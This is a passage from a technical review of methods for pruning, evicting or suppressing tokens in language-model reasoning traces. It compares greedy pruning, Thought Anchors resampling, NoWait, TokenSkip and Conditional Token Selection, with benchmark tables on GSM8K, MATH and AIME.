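where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the token's surprisal and *D*<sub>i</sub> is the total log-probability that all later tokens lose without it, the answer's tokens included. In the toy example, "So" gives 1.50 − 0.30 = 1.20, and the plus sign gives 0.10 − 4.01 = −3.91. Greedy pruning deletes the token with the highest value of Δ, so of two tokens that matter equally to the later text, it deletes the more surprising one. Predictable symbols have an advantage before anyone asks whether later steps need them.

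A symbol can still be kept because deleting it would make its neighbours harder to predict. Without the plus sign in "42 + 84 = 126", the model is less likely to predict 84, the equals sign and 126. The resulting loss may be large even if nothing later in the trace uses the equation. Words in prose are easier to remove, since "she then buys four" still reads well without "then". The joint objective would probably favour equations in any trace that contained them.

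One way to separate these effects would be to divide *D*<sub>i</sub> into the loss over the next few tokens and the loss in later steps. Another would be to plant a correct but irrelevant equation, such as 7 × 8 = 56, in the middle of a trace. If greedy pruning kept it as reliably as the relevant equations, their survival would be weak evidence that the model rereads them.

The answer-only objective avoids most of the problem because it leaves out the token's own surprisal and the token's effect on neighbouring reasoning. A modest excess of symbols remains under this objective. This excess is the study's best evidence that answers depend on symbols.

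A later method supports that reading. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, score tokens by their effect on the probability of the correct answer. They combine two measures:

- Necessity is how much the answer's probability falls when the researchers erase a token's internal state from a run with the full trace.
- Sufficiency is how much the probability rises when they copy that token's state into a run with no trace at all.

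Zhao and colleagues estimate both from gradients, which takes far less computation than deleting each token in turn. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, when half of all tokens were kept, their combined score kept 75% of numbers and 66% of mathematical operators. A surprisal score kept only 33% of numbers, and many of the tokens it kept were words like "therefore" and "so". A score based on accumulated attention kept 22% of numbers.

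So a method that doesn't reward fluent reasoning still favours numbers, though this may be partly because some of them are the answer. In a GSM8K trace that Zhao and colleagues show in detail, necessity is highest for the intermediate numbers and the final result, $120. A number that repeats the answer will affect the answer's probability whether or not the model used the earlier calculation.

Ranking tokens by necessity and by sufficiency also gives different results. In 100 MATH traces, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.07, and 28% of the tokens in the top 30% of one were also in the top 30% of the other, about what chance would produce. Both are reasonable measures of whether a token matters to the answer, so their disagreement is a good reason to specify the kind of removal when calling a token important.

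Other researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from predictability. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, treat the most predictable stretches of a trace as its core and the least predictable as redundant exploration. They measure each token's log-probability against the average for its own response:

$$z_t=\frac{\ell_t-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

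Here ℓ is a token's log-probability, and the bar and σ mark its mean and standard deviation over the response. Tokens with a positive *z* are more predictable than average, and responses with more of them were shorter and more often correct. For two Qwen models, accuracy rose by 31.4% from the lowest quarter of responses to the highest, while length fell by 57%. However, easy problems tend to produce confident, short, correct responses, so the correlation doesn't show that unpredictable tokens are useless.

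*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) divides traces into structural tokens, which form stock phrases, and organic tokens, which are specific to the problem. Once a stock phrase begins, its continuation is nearly certain, while organic tokens are much less predictable on average.

The digits of a computed result and the last words of "let me check that" can have equally low surprisal, because the calculation determines the digits and the phrase is common. A rule based on surprisal will treat them alike, whether it keeps predictable tokens or deletes them, so surprisal is a poor measure of importance.

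### What the thinned traces look like, and whether they teach

The pruned traces remain fairly readable. Singh and Hakkani-Tür had a language model grade 1,000 pruned Llama-3.1-8B traces against the originals at each of three keep fractions. The figures are percentages of traces.

| Property | Keep 0.7 | Keep 0.8 | Keep 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step structure intact | 57.3 | 78.8 | 92.2 |
| Coherent without gaps in phrasing | 62.0 | 76.1 | 92.2 |
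| Key quantities and equations clearly present | 94.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Usable as training text without cleanup | 67.1 | 85.9 | 94.1 |

Even at 0.7, the grader found no trace that was severely corrupted or had lost its mathematical content. Most of the damage was missing punctuation and small words. But the grader could also see the full trace, so it may have filled in gaps that would confuse a reader who had only the pruned version.

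Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested whether the surviving tokens carry useful reasoning by training weaker student models on the thinned traces. The students, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, solved 25% and 31% of GSM8K problems before this training. The stronger models that wrote the traces solved 82% and 91%. They also used MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

They compared greedy pruning with four other ways of shortening the same traces to the same length. TokenSkip uses a classifier trained on importance labels from GPT-4. H2O normally evicts cache entries, but here it ranked tokens by the attention they received, and the lowest-ranked tokens were deleted from the text. The other two methods deleted tokens based on surprisal and uniformly at random.

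Students trained on greedily pruned traces were the most accurate in every setting. Those trained on TokenSkip traces improved as more tokens were kept but remained less accurate. With surprisal and random deletion, student accuracy fell sharply when many tokens were removed. Every method still produced students that beat the untrained one, so training helped even when tokens were deleted at random.

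The students also learned to write more briefly. On GSM8K, those trained on complete traces averaged 189 tokens, and those trained at a keep fraction of 0.7 averaged 134, dropping articles and merging steps as their training text did.

These results show that the thinned traces are good training material, but not necessarily that they contain the tokens an answer needs. A student has to learn to write the trace as well as use it, and the joint objective selects traces that are probable as text. That may be why students did worse when the pruning used the answer-only objective.

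But fluency can't fully explain the results. If it did, pruning with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the student, should have produced the text easiest for the student to learn. Instead, it lowered the student's accuracy by more than the change of objective did. The stronger pruner was apparently better at selecting which content to keep.

Zhao and colleagues also found that traces thinned by surprisal make poor training text. When they trained models on the models' own thinned traces, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 29.2% of its accuracy on GSM8K with surprisal deletion, 4.3% with TokenSkip and 2.4% with the score Zhao and colleagues developed. They did not include greedy pruning in the comparison, though they cite it and describe repeated deletion as computationally demanding.

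### Longer traces

The compute needed for greedy pruning grows quickly with trace length because the method rescores the whole text for every candidate token at every step. Pruning 8,000 GSM8K traces of about 250 tokens each to a keep fraction of 0.7 took around 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. One such trace needs about 16,000 scorings. A trace of 17,000 tokens, like those Qwen3-8B writes on AIME, would need about 74 million, each of a much longer text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür limited the study to traces of up to about 500 tokens.

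They suggest deleting several tokens at a time, or using the attention-based predictor instead of full rescoring. Rankings stay fairly accurate over short stretches, so deleting several tokens at a time might work. Nobody seems to have repeated greedy pruning on traces of thousands of tokens.

The models were also instruction-tuned ones that tend to solve a GSM8K problem in one pass, whereas reasoning models backtrack, recheck and try alternatives. In *Thought Anchors*, traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences on difficult maths problems. A trace like that may state an intermediate result many times, in which case deleting a single symbol would do less harm, or it may refer back to early results more often, in which case deleting some of them would do more.

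Singh and Hakkani-Tür also kept only traces with correct answers, so their rankings can't show which tokens lead a model to a wrong answer, or whether symbols matter as much when a calculation is wrong.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on long traces in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*. They used two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with outputs of up to 16,384 tokens, and scored each trace token by the attention it received from the tokens of the final answer. They then deleted the lowest-scoring tokens and asked the model to answer from the question and the rest of the trace.

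With about 30% of the trace left, accuracy was close to that with the full trace on all six benchmarks, and much higher than after random deletion. Text deletion thus confirmed an attention-based ranking, which was unexpected given the evidence in the previous section. However, this ranking uses only attention from the answer, so it can't be computed until the answer is finished.

The result is less informative about the reasoning itself. By the end of a long trace, a model has usually stated its conclusion, often more than once, and the answer's tokens probably attend to those statements. If the statements are among the surviving 30% of tokens, the model only has to copy the answer. Repeating the test after deleting every mention of the final answer would show how much the model depends on the steps that led to it.

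Guo and colleagues also report that high-scoring tokens are more often content words and low-scoring ones more often function words. They count only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names as content words, and group everything else, including digits and operators, with function words such as "the" and "of". The analysis therefore can't show whether equations survive in long traces, though the result resembles the GSM8K pattern.

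*Less is Not Worse* removed groups of tokens from reasoning chains by position instead of token type. It found that the middle was the most redundant, while the beginning and end were crucial for the final result. A GSM8K chain has little middle to remove, but the middle of a 17,000-token trace can contain thousands of equations. In a trace that long, a token's position may matter more than whether it is a symbol or a word.

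## Removing whole sentences and words such as "wait"

Guo and colleagues could rank a trace's tokens only once the final answer existed. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does something similar while the model is still writing. Choi and colleagues studied the end-of-thinking token, which closes a trace, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This token often attends to passages that open the reasoning or sum up a conclusion. The text it gives little weight tends to come in continuous stretches, such as an approach the model tried and dropped, so Choi and colleagues removed text in chunks.

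### Evicting the chunks that matter least to a provisional conclusion

Their method interrupts the model every 200 tokens (every 100 for a Llama model) and works as follows:

1. Append an instruction to stop thinking and sum up in one sentence, followed by the end-of-thinking token. The model never writes the summary.
2. In every layer and head, record the attention weight that the end-of-thinking token gives to each token in the trace.
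3. Split the trace into chunks at marker words such as "Wait", "Alternatively", "So" and "Therefore". In each layer, a chunk's score is the average weight over its tokens and all heads.
4. Evict *k* tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring chunk and moving up. If only part of a chunk has to go, each head evicts the tokens to which it gave the least weight.
5. Remove the instruction and let the model continue.

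Suppose *k* is 50, the lowest-scoring chunk has 30 tokens, and the next-lowest has 80. The method evicts all of the lowest-scoring chunk and 20 tokens from the next-lowest, and those 20 can differ between heads.

Choi and colleagues tested three distilled models on six maths sets, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two larger models. AMC 2023 contains 40 problems from an easier contest than AIME.

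| Test set | Qwen-7B, full attention | Qwen-7B, pruned | Llama-8B, full attention | Llama-8B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Average of all six | 57.9 | 63.4 | 52.6 | 55.9 |

Accuracy rose although the model had less to read. The cache shrank by an average of only 3.3% for Qwen and 0.6% for Llama. The share of tokens evicted was probably larger, because a pruned run can generate more tokens. On a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, the pruned Qwen cache was 10% larger than the full one.

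On the AIME 2025 contest problems, the method of Choi and colleagues raised the Qwen model's score from 7 correct answers to 11, in a single run with a fixed random seed. Evicting tokens at random within the same framework raised it to 10. On AIME 2024, random eviction gave no gain, and their method gave three more correct answers. Choosing which tokens to evict may therefore help, but the evidence comes from only a handful of problems.

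The token limit may explain some of the improvement. On AIME 2025, the full-attention runs of the Qwen model averaged about 7,100 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit without an answer. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40.0% accuracy for the same model on the same contest with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If eviction stops the model from circling back to an old approach, the model may reach an answer sooner. That would be useful, but it would not mean that the evicted text had been causing errors.

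Accuracy falls when the method has to save a lot of memory. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 42.6% of MATH-500 with the full cache, 40.2% with half of it and 36.0% with a quarter. H2O scored 39.2% with half the cache and 34.6% with a quarter. All methods kept the prompt outside the budget, so these losses come only from removing parts of the trace.

### Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling

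Eviction tests whether a model can carry on without a passage it has already written, while *Thought Anchors* measures how the solution changes if the model writes a different sentence at a given point. The paper uses ten hard MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight kinds, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing and expressing uncertainty.

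For each sentence *S*, the researchers had the model finish the trace 100 times with *S* in place. They then had it finish the trace another 100 times from just before *S*, so that it wrote some other sentence *T* there. They dropped the runs in which *T* meant nearly the same as *S*, judged by a separate model that compares sentence meanings. The importance of *S* is the gap between the two distributions of final answers:

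$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the final answer when *S* stays, *A′* is the final answer when *T* replaces it, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when *A* and *A′* have the same distribution. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs reach the right answer with *S* and 30 of 100 do with *T* in its place, and that all the other runs give the same wrong answer. The importance of *S* is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If 78 of 100 runs succeeded with *T*, it would be about 0.001.

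One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over the next few sentences, the share of runs that end correctly falls. In sentence 13, the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" in decimal, and the share jumps. It works out that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits. This conflicts with its earlier answer, so it checks the arithmetic and keeps 19. Sentence 13 has the highest importance in the trace, although it contains no calculation.

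On average, too, sentences that plan, or that express uncertainty and reconsider, affect the answer most. Computations, recalled facts and self-checks affect it less, and sentences that state the final answer affect it least. An 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model gave similar results for the common kinds of sentence. The study left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, so it did not measure the long rounds of rechecking that often end a trace.

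### Why planning sentences matter here and equations mattered before

This seems to contradict greedy pruning, which favoured equations over narration, but the methods differ. Greedy pruning leaves the rest of the finished text unchanged, whereas resampling discards everything after the sentence and has the model rewrite it.

In the base-16 trace, the model computes that 16⁴ is 65,536. If it didn't write that sentence, it would probably do the same calculation a line or two later, because it has already decided to convert the number to decimal. Resampling therefore gives the calculation little importance. But deleting it from the finished text would leave a gap, because the following lines use 65,536. The reverse is true of sentence 13, which proposes the conversion. Without it, the model may never try converting to decimal, but once the conversion is written out, the later lines don't need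 the proposal.

A second measure in *Thought Anchors* supports this explanation. The paper stopped the model before and after each sentence, made it answer at once, and compared the answers. Computations changed the answer most. Like greedy pruning, this test makes the model work with the existing text, where a newly computed number affects the answer more than a plan does.

The material also differs. Greedy pruning used GSM8K solutions, which usually follow a single route, while *Thought Anchors* chose problems the model often gets wrong, where the choice of route matters more. The filter on similar sentences also makes the results for computations less certain. A resampled computation usually comes out much the same, so the filter leaves few runs to compare, and *Thought Anchors* warns that estimates from fewer than about ten runs are unreliable.

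*Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that models often regenerate an idea later in the trace after an experimenter removes it, which can make a necessary idea look dispensable. It therefore adds a stricter measure that counts only runs in which the idea never reappears.

### Whether later sentences reread the plans

A sentence can have high importance under resampling even if the model doesn't reread it later. Sentence 13 leads directly to sentence 14, in which the model decides to try the decimal route, and the rest of the reasoning could follow from sentence 14 without any later token attending to sentence 13.

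*Thought Anchors* tests this more directly by blocking all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, blocking sentence 32, where the model arrives at 419,430, strongly affected sentence 46, where it decides to check its calculations, and sentence 59, where it confirms them. Blocking sentence 12, where the model first doubts the answer of 20 bits, affected sentence 66, where it works out that leading zeros don't count. So this model reread both a computed result and a doubt, and it reread the doubt more than 50 sentences later.

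That evidence comes from one trace, and blocking attention gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Across the 20 traces, the effects of blocking and resampling agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also measures effects that pass through the sentences in between.

The researchers also tested whether accuracy depends on the receiver heads, which attend more to sentences about planning, uncertainty and checking. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when they were receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they were other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the gap was too small to be reliable. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference is modest given how many heads were disabled.

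A sentence's position may explain part of why attention heads favour it. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) used three language models to label the steps in a set of traces. Planning made up 33% of steps in the early part, 11% in the middle and 6% at the end. Conclusions made up 30% of steps at the end and almost none earlier. If some heads favour the beginning of a trace, they will also seem to favour planning. The same problem affects the finding that the end-of-thinking token attends to openings and conclusions. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges the effect of position and reports that exploratory checks did not overturn its results.

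### Banning "wait" during generation

Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace starts with "Alternatively". Words like this, "wait" and "hmm" often mark the point where a reasoning model stops to check or change course. Researchers have tested whether models need these words mostly by suppression, which prevents the model from writing them. The model then writes something else, and everything after it can change. Suppression therefore tests whether a model needs to hesitate, but testing whether it rereads the hesitation requires letting it write the word and then removing it.

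Wang, Feng and colleagues call their suppression method NoWait. They ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, collected frequent words such as "wait", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again", and found every token in a model's vocabulary that contains one of them. After removing unintended matches by hand (such as "Ohio", which contains "oh"), they lowered the remaining tokens' scores so far that the model almost never chooses them. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average output length on AIME 2025, from five runs of each model.

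| Model | Training | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, NoWait | Tokens, normal | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 66.7 | 68.0 | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | reinforcement learning | 59.3 | 62.7 | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning | 66.7 | 64.4 | 14,987 | 12,930 |
| Qwen3-14B | distilled | 78.0 | 61.3 | 14,765 | 12,104 |
| Qwen3-8B | distilled | 74.6 | 60.0 | 16,094 | 13,674 |
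| Qwen3-4B | distilled | 70.0 | 56.7 | 18,086 | 12,213 |
| Qwen-7B, from DeepSeek-R1 | distilled | 40.0 | 31.3 | 13,767 | 8,236 |

For the first three models, outputs were 13–31% shorter across three maths contests with little change in accuracy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning. Accuracy fell more on science questions, with Qwen3-32B dropping from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

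The distilled models lost far more accuracy on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned the form of a reasoning trace by imitation and depend on it. The contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks in the table, because Qwen3-32B did unusually badly in the normal condition, scoring below the three smaller Qwen3 models. On AIME 2024, where it had the highest normal score of the four, NoWait raised its accuracy by 2 points and lowered the others' by about 5.

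NoWait also bans specific spellings, so a model can still express the same meaning in another language. In one published trace, the vision model QvQ-72B wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences. All three English words were on the banned list. On a contest problem, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid root and verified its answer once under NoWait, but it repeated less of its work. Its normal trace had derived the same algebra five times. Because models under NoWait still check their work, the experiment does not show that they can do without checking.

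### A study that found these words crucial

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At each step of a trace, they estimated the mutual information between the model's last-layer internal state and its representation of the correct answer. It was usually low and stable, but it rose sharply at no more than 5% of steps. They converted the states at these peaks into the words the model was about to write, and the most frequent words included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore".

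Qian and colleagues then set the probability of a number of these words, such as "Wait", to zero during generation. Accuracy fell on several maths benchmarks, while banning the same number of other tokens had little or no effect. The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes improved briefly as they banned more words. They also found that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead. They conclude that these words are critical to reasoning performance.

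The two studies ban different words. For a related experiment, Qian and colleagues list the words they kept after dropping punctuation and single characters, including "So", "Let", "I", "First", "Then", "If" and "To". Banning words like these disrupts ordinary sentences as well as self-reflection. Their control, which bans random tokens, may also be too weak. If those tokens came from the whole vocabulary, the model would rarely have used most of them, so banning them would change little. A better control would ban words that are equally common but have no role in reflection.

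The models also differ. Five of the six in Qian and colleagues' study are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and distilled models are the ones that NoWait harms. But distillation can't be the whole explanation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the scores of eight hesitation words and phrases in a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems of five difficulty levels. Accuracy barely fell, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. Together, these results suggest that hesitation words are mostly dispensable on easier problems, and that distilled models start to need them, or the reasoning they introduce, on hard ones.

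The information peaks are weak evidence about rereading. The state that predicts "Wait" belongs to the token before it, so the information was present before the model wrote the word. The peak could reflect the end of a thought, when the model has just gathered the information it has and is about to start a new sentence. The traces Qian and colleagues measured also averaged only about 500 tokens, which suggests they were just the openings of much longer ones.

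Changing a model's internal activity can also suppress hesitation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) identifies features, or patterns of internal activity, that make a model more likely to write hesitation words. Disabling them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy held on three of four benchmarks.

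### Which hesitations do useful work

*DoubtLess* (2026) shortens traces by steering a model away from wordy continuations. Most of the tokens it saves would have come after the correct answer first appeared. The method makes words such as "but" and "alternatively" less likely after that point, but hardly changes their probability before it. Some checks still mattered. In one AIME problem, a check recovered a root that the model had wrongly excluded.

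*Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar division, based on the point where the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually introduces a double-check. Removing a "wait" after the jump, along with the text it introduces, should do little harm if the answer was already right.

When a check finds an error, the later reasoning seems to draw on the correction and make little use of the faulty step. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyses, 64% of the steps were correct before a local check with an explicit correction, and 84% were correct afterwards. The corrected step supported the correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original. Most corrected steps therefore played no part in the correct answer, which fits the finding in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) that only a small subset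 of steps affects a model's answer.

### Removing text the model has already written

Some evidence suggests that models reread a hesitation word, at least over a short distance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, inserting a single "wait" made further ones up to 100 times more probable over the next 20 positions. This may be why suppressing such words saves so much text. However, inserting a word can't show whether the answer depends on it.

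Removal experiments haven't isolated the effect of the word "wait". The greedy pruning experiments used short solutions that rarely contain it. Choi and colleagues' method starts a new chunk at "Wait", so it evicts the word together with the passage that follows. A direct test would let a reasoning model write "Wait" and the check that follows, then evict only the cache entries for "Wait" and compare the result with evicting those for an ordinary word in a similar position.

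*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) has a cleaner test of deleting whole passages. The researchers took traces that had led to a wrong answer, cut them off partway, and deleted a branch in which the model had tried an approach and failed. The model then continued from the shortened text eight times for each trace. It processed the remaining text afresh, so the cache kept nothing from the branch. Accuracy rose by roughly 8–14% in both models tested. Replacing the branch with a short summary also raised accuracy, but by less.

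So a model does read its failed attempts, and they make it more likely to fail again. The size of the effect is less certain, because all these traces had ended badly. Their text was probably unhelpful on average, so deleting a different passage of the same length might also have raised accuracy. That doesn't easily explain why replacing the failed attempt with a summary, which removes the same passage, raises accuracy less. Even a brief mention of a failed approach seems to make the model more likely to return to it.

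## Training models on traces with tokens removed

Most of the experiments so far left the model unchanged and altered only its text or its cache. A researcher can also delete tokens from thousands of finished traces, train a model on what remains, and test whether it solves new problems while writing in the same shortened style. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later researchers use for comparison.

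### How TokenSkip works

TokenSkip trains a model on shortened versions of its own reasoning:

1. The model solves the problems in a training set, 7,473 from GSM8K or 7,500 from MATH. The researchers discard traces that end in a wrong answer.
2. A separate model, LLMLingua-2, gives each token in a trace an importance score.
3. The researchers pick a keep fraction for the trace at random, from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and delete the lowest-scoring tokens.
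4. They train the model to write the thinned trace and the unchanged answer when it receives the question and the keep fraction.

After training, a user adds a keep fraction to a question, and the model writes a trace of roughly that fraction of the full length. It writes the shortened trace directly, so it never has the missing tokens to read.

LLMLingua-2 is a small language model that other researchers built to shorten prompts. They had GPT-4 mark the tokens worth keeping and trained the small model to predict those marks. A token's importance score is the predicted probability that it is worth keeping. LLMLingua-2 reads text in both directions, so a token's score can depend on the text after it. Xia and colleagues preferred it to surprisal, which gives low scores to the ends of sentences because they are easy to predict. They note that LLMLingua-2 was not specifically trained on mathematical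 text.

The score threshold for keeping a token is a percentile of the scores within its trace. At a keep fraction of 0.6, the threshold is the 40th percentile, so the highest-scoring 60% of tokens are kept. (The published formula uses the 60th percentile, which would keep only 40%, but the reported token counts match the 40th.) Because the threshold is set separately for each trace, a terse trace loses the same share of its tokens as a wordy one.

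In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find Leo's age, given that Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. In the full trace, the model works out in numbered sentences that Marcus is 26 − 5 = 21 and Leo is 2 × 21 = 42. The thinned trace starts "break down Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21" and ends "Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42". It keeps every number in the calculation and drops words such as "so" and "since". The scoring is not entirely sensible, because it drops the first equals sign but keeps "break down".

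Llama-3.1-8B could expand this fragment back into a full solution, which Xia and colleagues take as evidence that traces remain understandable after tokens are removed. But the model was also given the question, and it solves 86% of GSM8K problems unaided, so it may have solved the problem again instead of reconstructing the solution from the fragment.

### Results on short traces

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, before training and afterwards at three keep fractions.

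| Model | Before training | Keep 0.7 | Keep 0.6 | Keep 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.1 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 78.2 |

At a keep fraction of 0.6, Qwen2.5-14B's average trace fell from 313 tokens to 181, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 points, or about five problems out of 1,319. At a keep fraction of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B's average trace fell from 213 tokens to 113, and its accuracy fell by 8 points.

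When Xia and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B off at about half its usual length, it solved only 7.0% of the problems, presumably because most traces had not reached an answer. When they prompted it to halve the words in its reasoning, it still wrote 189 tokens and scored 83.7%. These baselines show that TokenSkip shortens traces better than a length limit or an instruction does, but testing whether LLMLingua-2 picked the right tokens would require a model trained on traces with random deletions. Singh and Hakkani-Tür later ran that control alongside their greedily pruned training data, and random deletion did much worse when it removed many tokens, so the choice of tokens matters.

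Larger Qwen models lost less accuracy. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding shortcuts between the important tokens. They may also need less of the trace for grade-school problems. Training a model to answer without a trace would have shown how much it needs one.

On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 48.6% to 46.7% at a keep fraction of 0.7 and to 40.2% at 0.5. Part of this loss comes from the test's output limit. Xia and colleagues shortened the limit in step with the keep fraction, from 1,024 tokens to 512 at 0.5, which probably cut off some answers. With the full limit restored, the models trained at 0.7 to 0.9 beat the original by 1.3 to 2.6 points. This gain may also come from the limit, since a model that writes more briefly is less likely to hit it.

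Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, reran TokenSkip with Qwen2.5-7B and found a much larger loss of accuracy on MATH-500, from 71.2% to 50.4% with 57% of the tokens. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 83.4% with half the tokens. The original traces were under 600 tokens on both tests, so deletion seems to reduce accuracy more on harder problems even when the traces are short. Fan and colleagues attribute the losses to LLMLingua-2 sometimes deleting numbers, operators and logical connectives, and to the resulting telegraphic text being unlike what the model normally writes.

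### Conditional Token Selection

LLMLingua-2 scores a token without any special attention to the question or the answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, developed Conditional Token Selection, which scores a token by how much easier it is to predict once the question and the answer are known. The probabilities come from a small language model, which they call the reference model. They use perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability:

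$$r_i=\frac{1}{P(y_i\mid y_{<i})}-\frac{1}{P(y_i\mid q,a,y_{<i})}$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the token, *y*<sub><i</sub> is the trace before it, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer. A high score means the token is closely tied to this problem. The method splits each trace into equal segments and keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each, so it removes about the same share of tokens from every part of the trace.

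With an off-the-shelf reference model, this method deleted numbers and variables. It dropped the 3 from "1/3" in a trace about a company digging a tunnel, and in another trace it dropped the variable *v*, which stood for the speed of flowing water. Both were needed to follow the later equations.

A likely reason is that perplexity treats numbers and words differently. Invented probabilities for three tokens from the tunnel trace show how:

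| Token | Probability without question and answer | Probability with them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "construction" | 0.002 | 0.5 | 498 |
| the 3 in "1/3" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.75 |
| "so" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only ten digits can follow "1/", so even a model that hasn't seen the question gives the correct digit a fair probability, which limits that digit's score. An unexpected word can score in the hundreds. The 3 in "1/3" therefore ranks far below "construction", although solving the problem requires the 3 and not the type of company.

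Yuan and colleagues therefore retrained the reference model to predict condensed reasoning steps from the question and the answer. To produce these steps, they had DeepSeek-R1 condense 54 million tokens of reasoning to the most important 8 million, with instructions to delete words without adding or reordering any. The retraining makes numbers and variables more predictable when the model has both the question and the answer, which raises their scores. With the retrained model, the 3 stayed in the trace.

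The retraining mattered less than the example suggests. Yuan and colleagues compared versions with and without it, and with and without the question and answer in the scoring. Including the question and answer improved accuracy on MATH-500 much more than retraining did, and the team considers the off-the-shelf model good enough when resources are limited. Losing an occasional digit may do little harm in training because the model can still find the 3 in the question.

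### Results on long traces

Yuan and colleagues gave their models a harder task than Xia and colleagues, who shortened reasoning that their models already wrote. Yuan and colleagues took ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write short solutions, and trained them to imitate about 9,300 long maths traces from DeepSeek-R1 with some tokens removed. The table gives the accuracy (%) and average number of reasoning tokens for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500.

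| Keep fraction | Conditional Token Selection: accuracy | Tokens | TokenSkip: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (nothing deleted) | 90.2 | 5,012 | 90.2 | 5,012 |
| 0.9 | 91.6 | 4,703 | 86.6 | 4,941 |
| 0.8 | 90.8 | 4,922 | 83.4 | 5,549 |
| 0.7 | 86.4 | 3,310 | 78.2 | 6,566 |
| 0.6 | 81.0 | 3,787 | 62.8 | 8,595 |
| 0.5 | 75.6 | 2,036 | 47.8 | 9,824 |

Conditional Token Selection scores higher than TokenSkip throughout the table, but its lead at 0.5 is exaggerated. The fractions are targets, and at 0.5 Conditional Token Selection actually kept 58% of the tokens, while TokenSkip kept 50%. A fairer comparison is with TokenSkip at 0.6, where TokenSkip kept 62% and scored 62.8%. Conditional Token Selection at 0.5 still scores 13 points higher than that.

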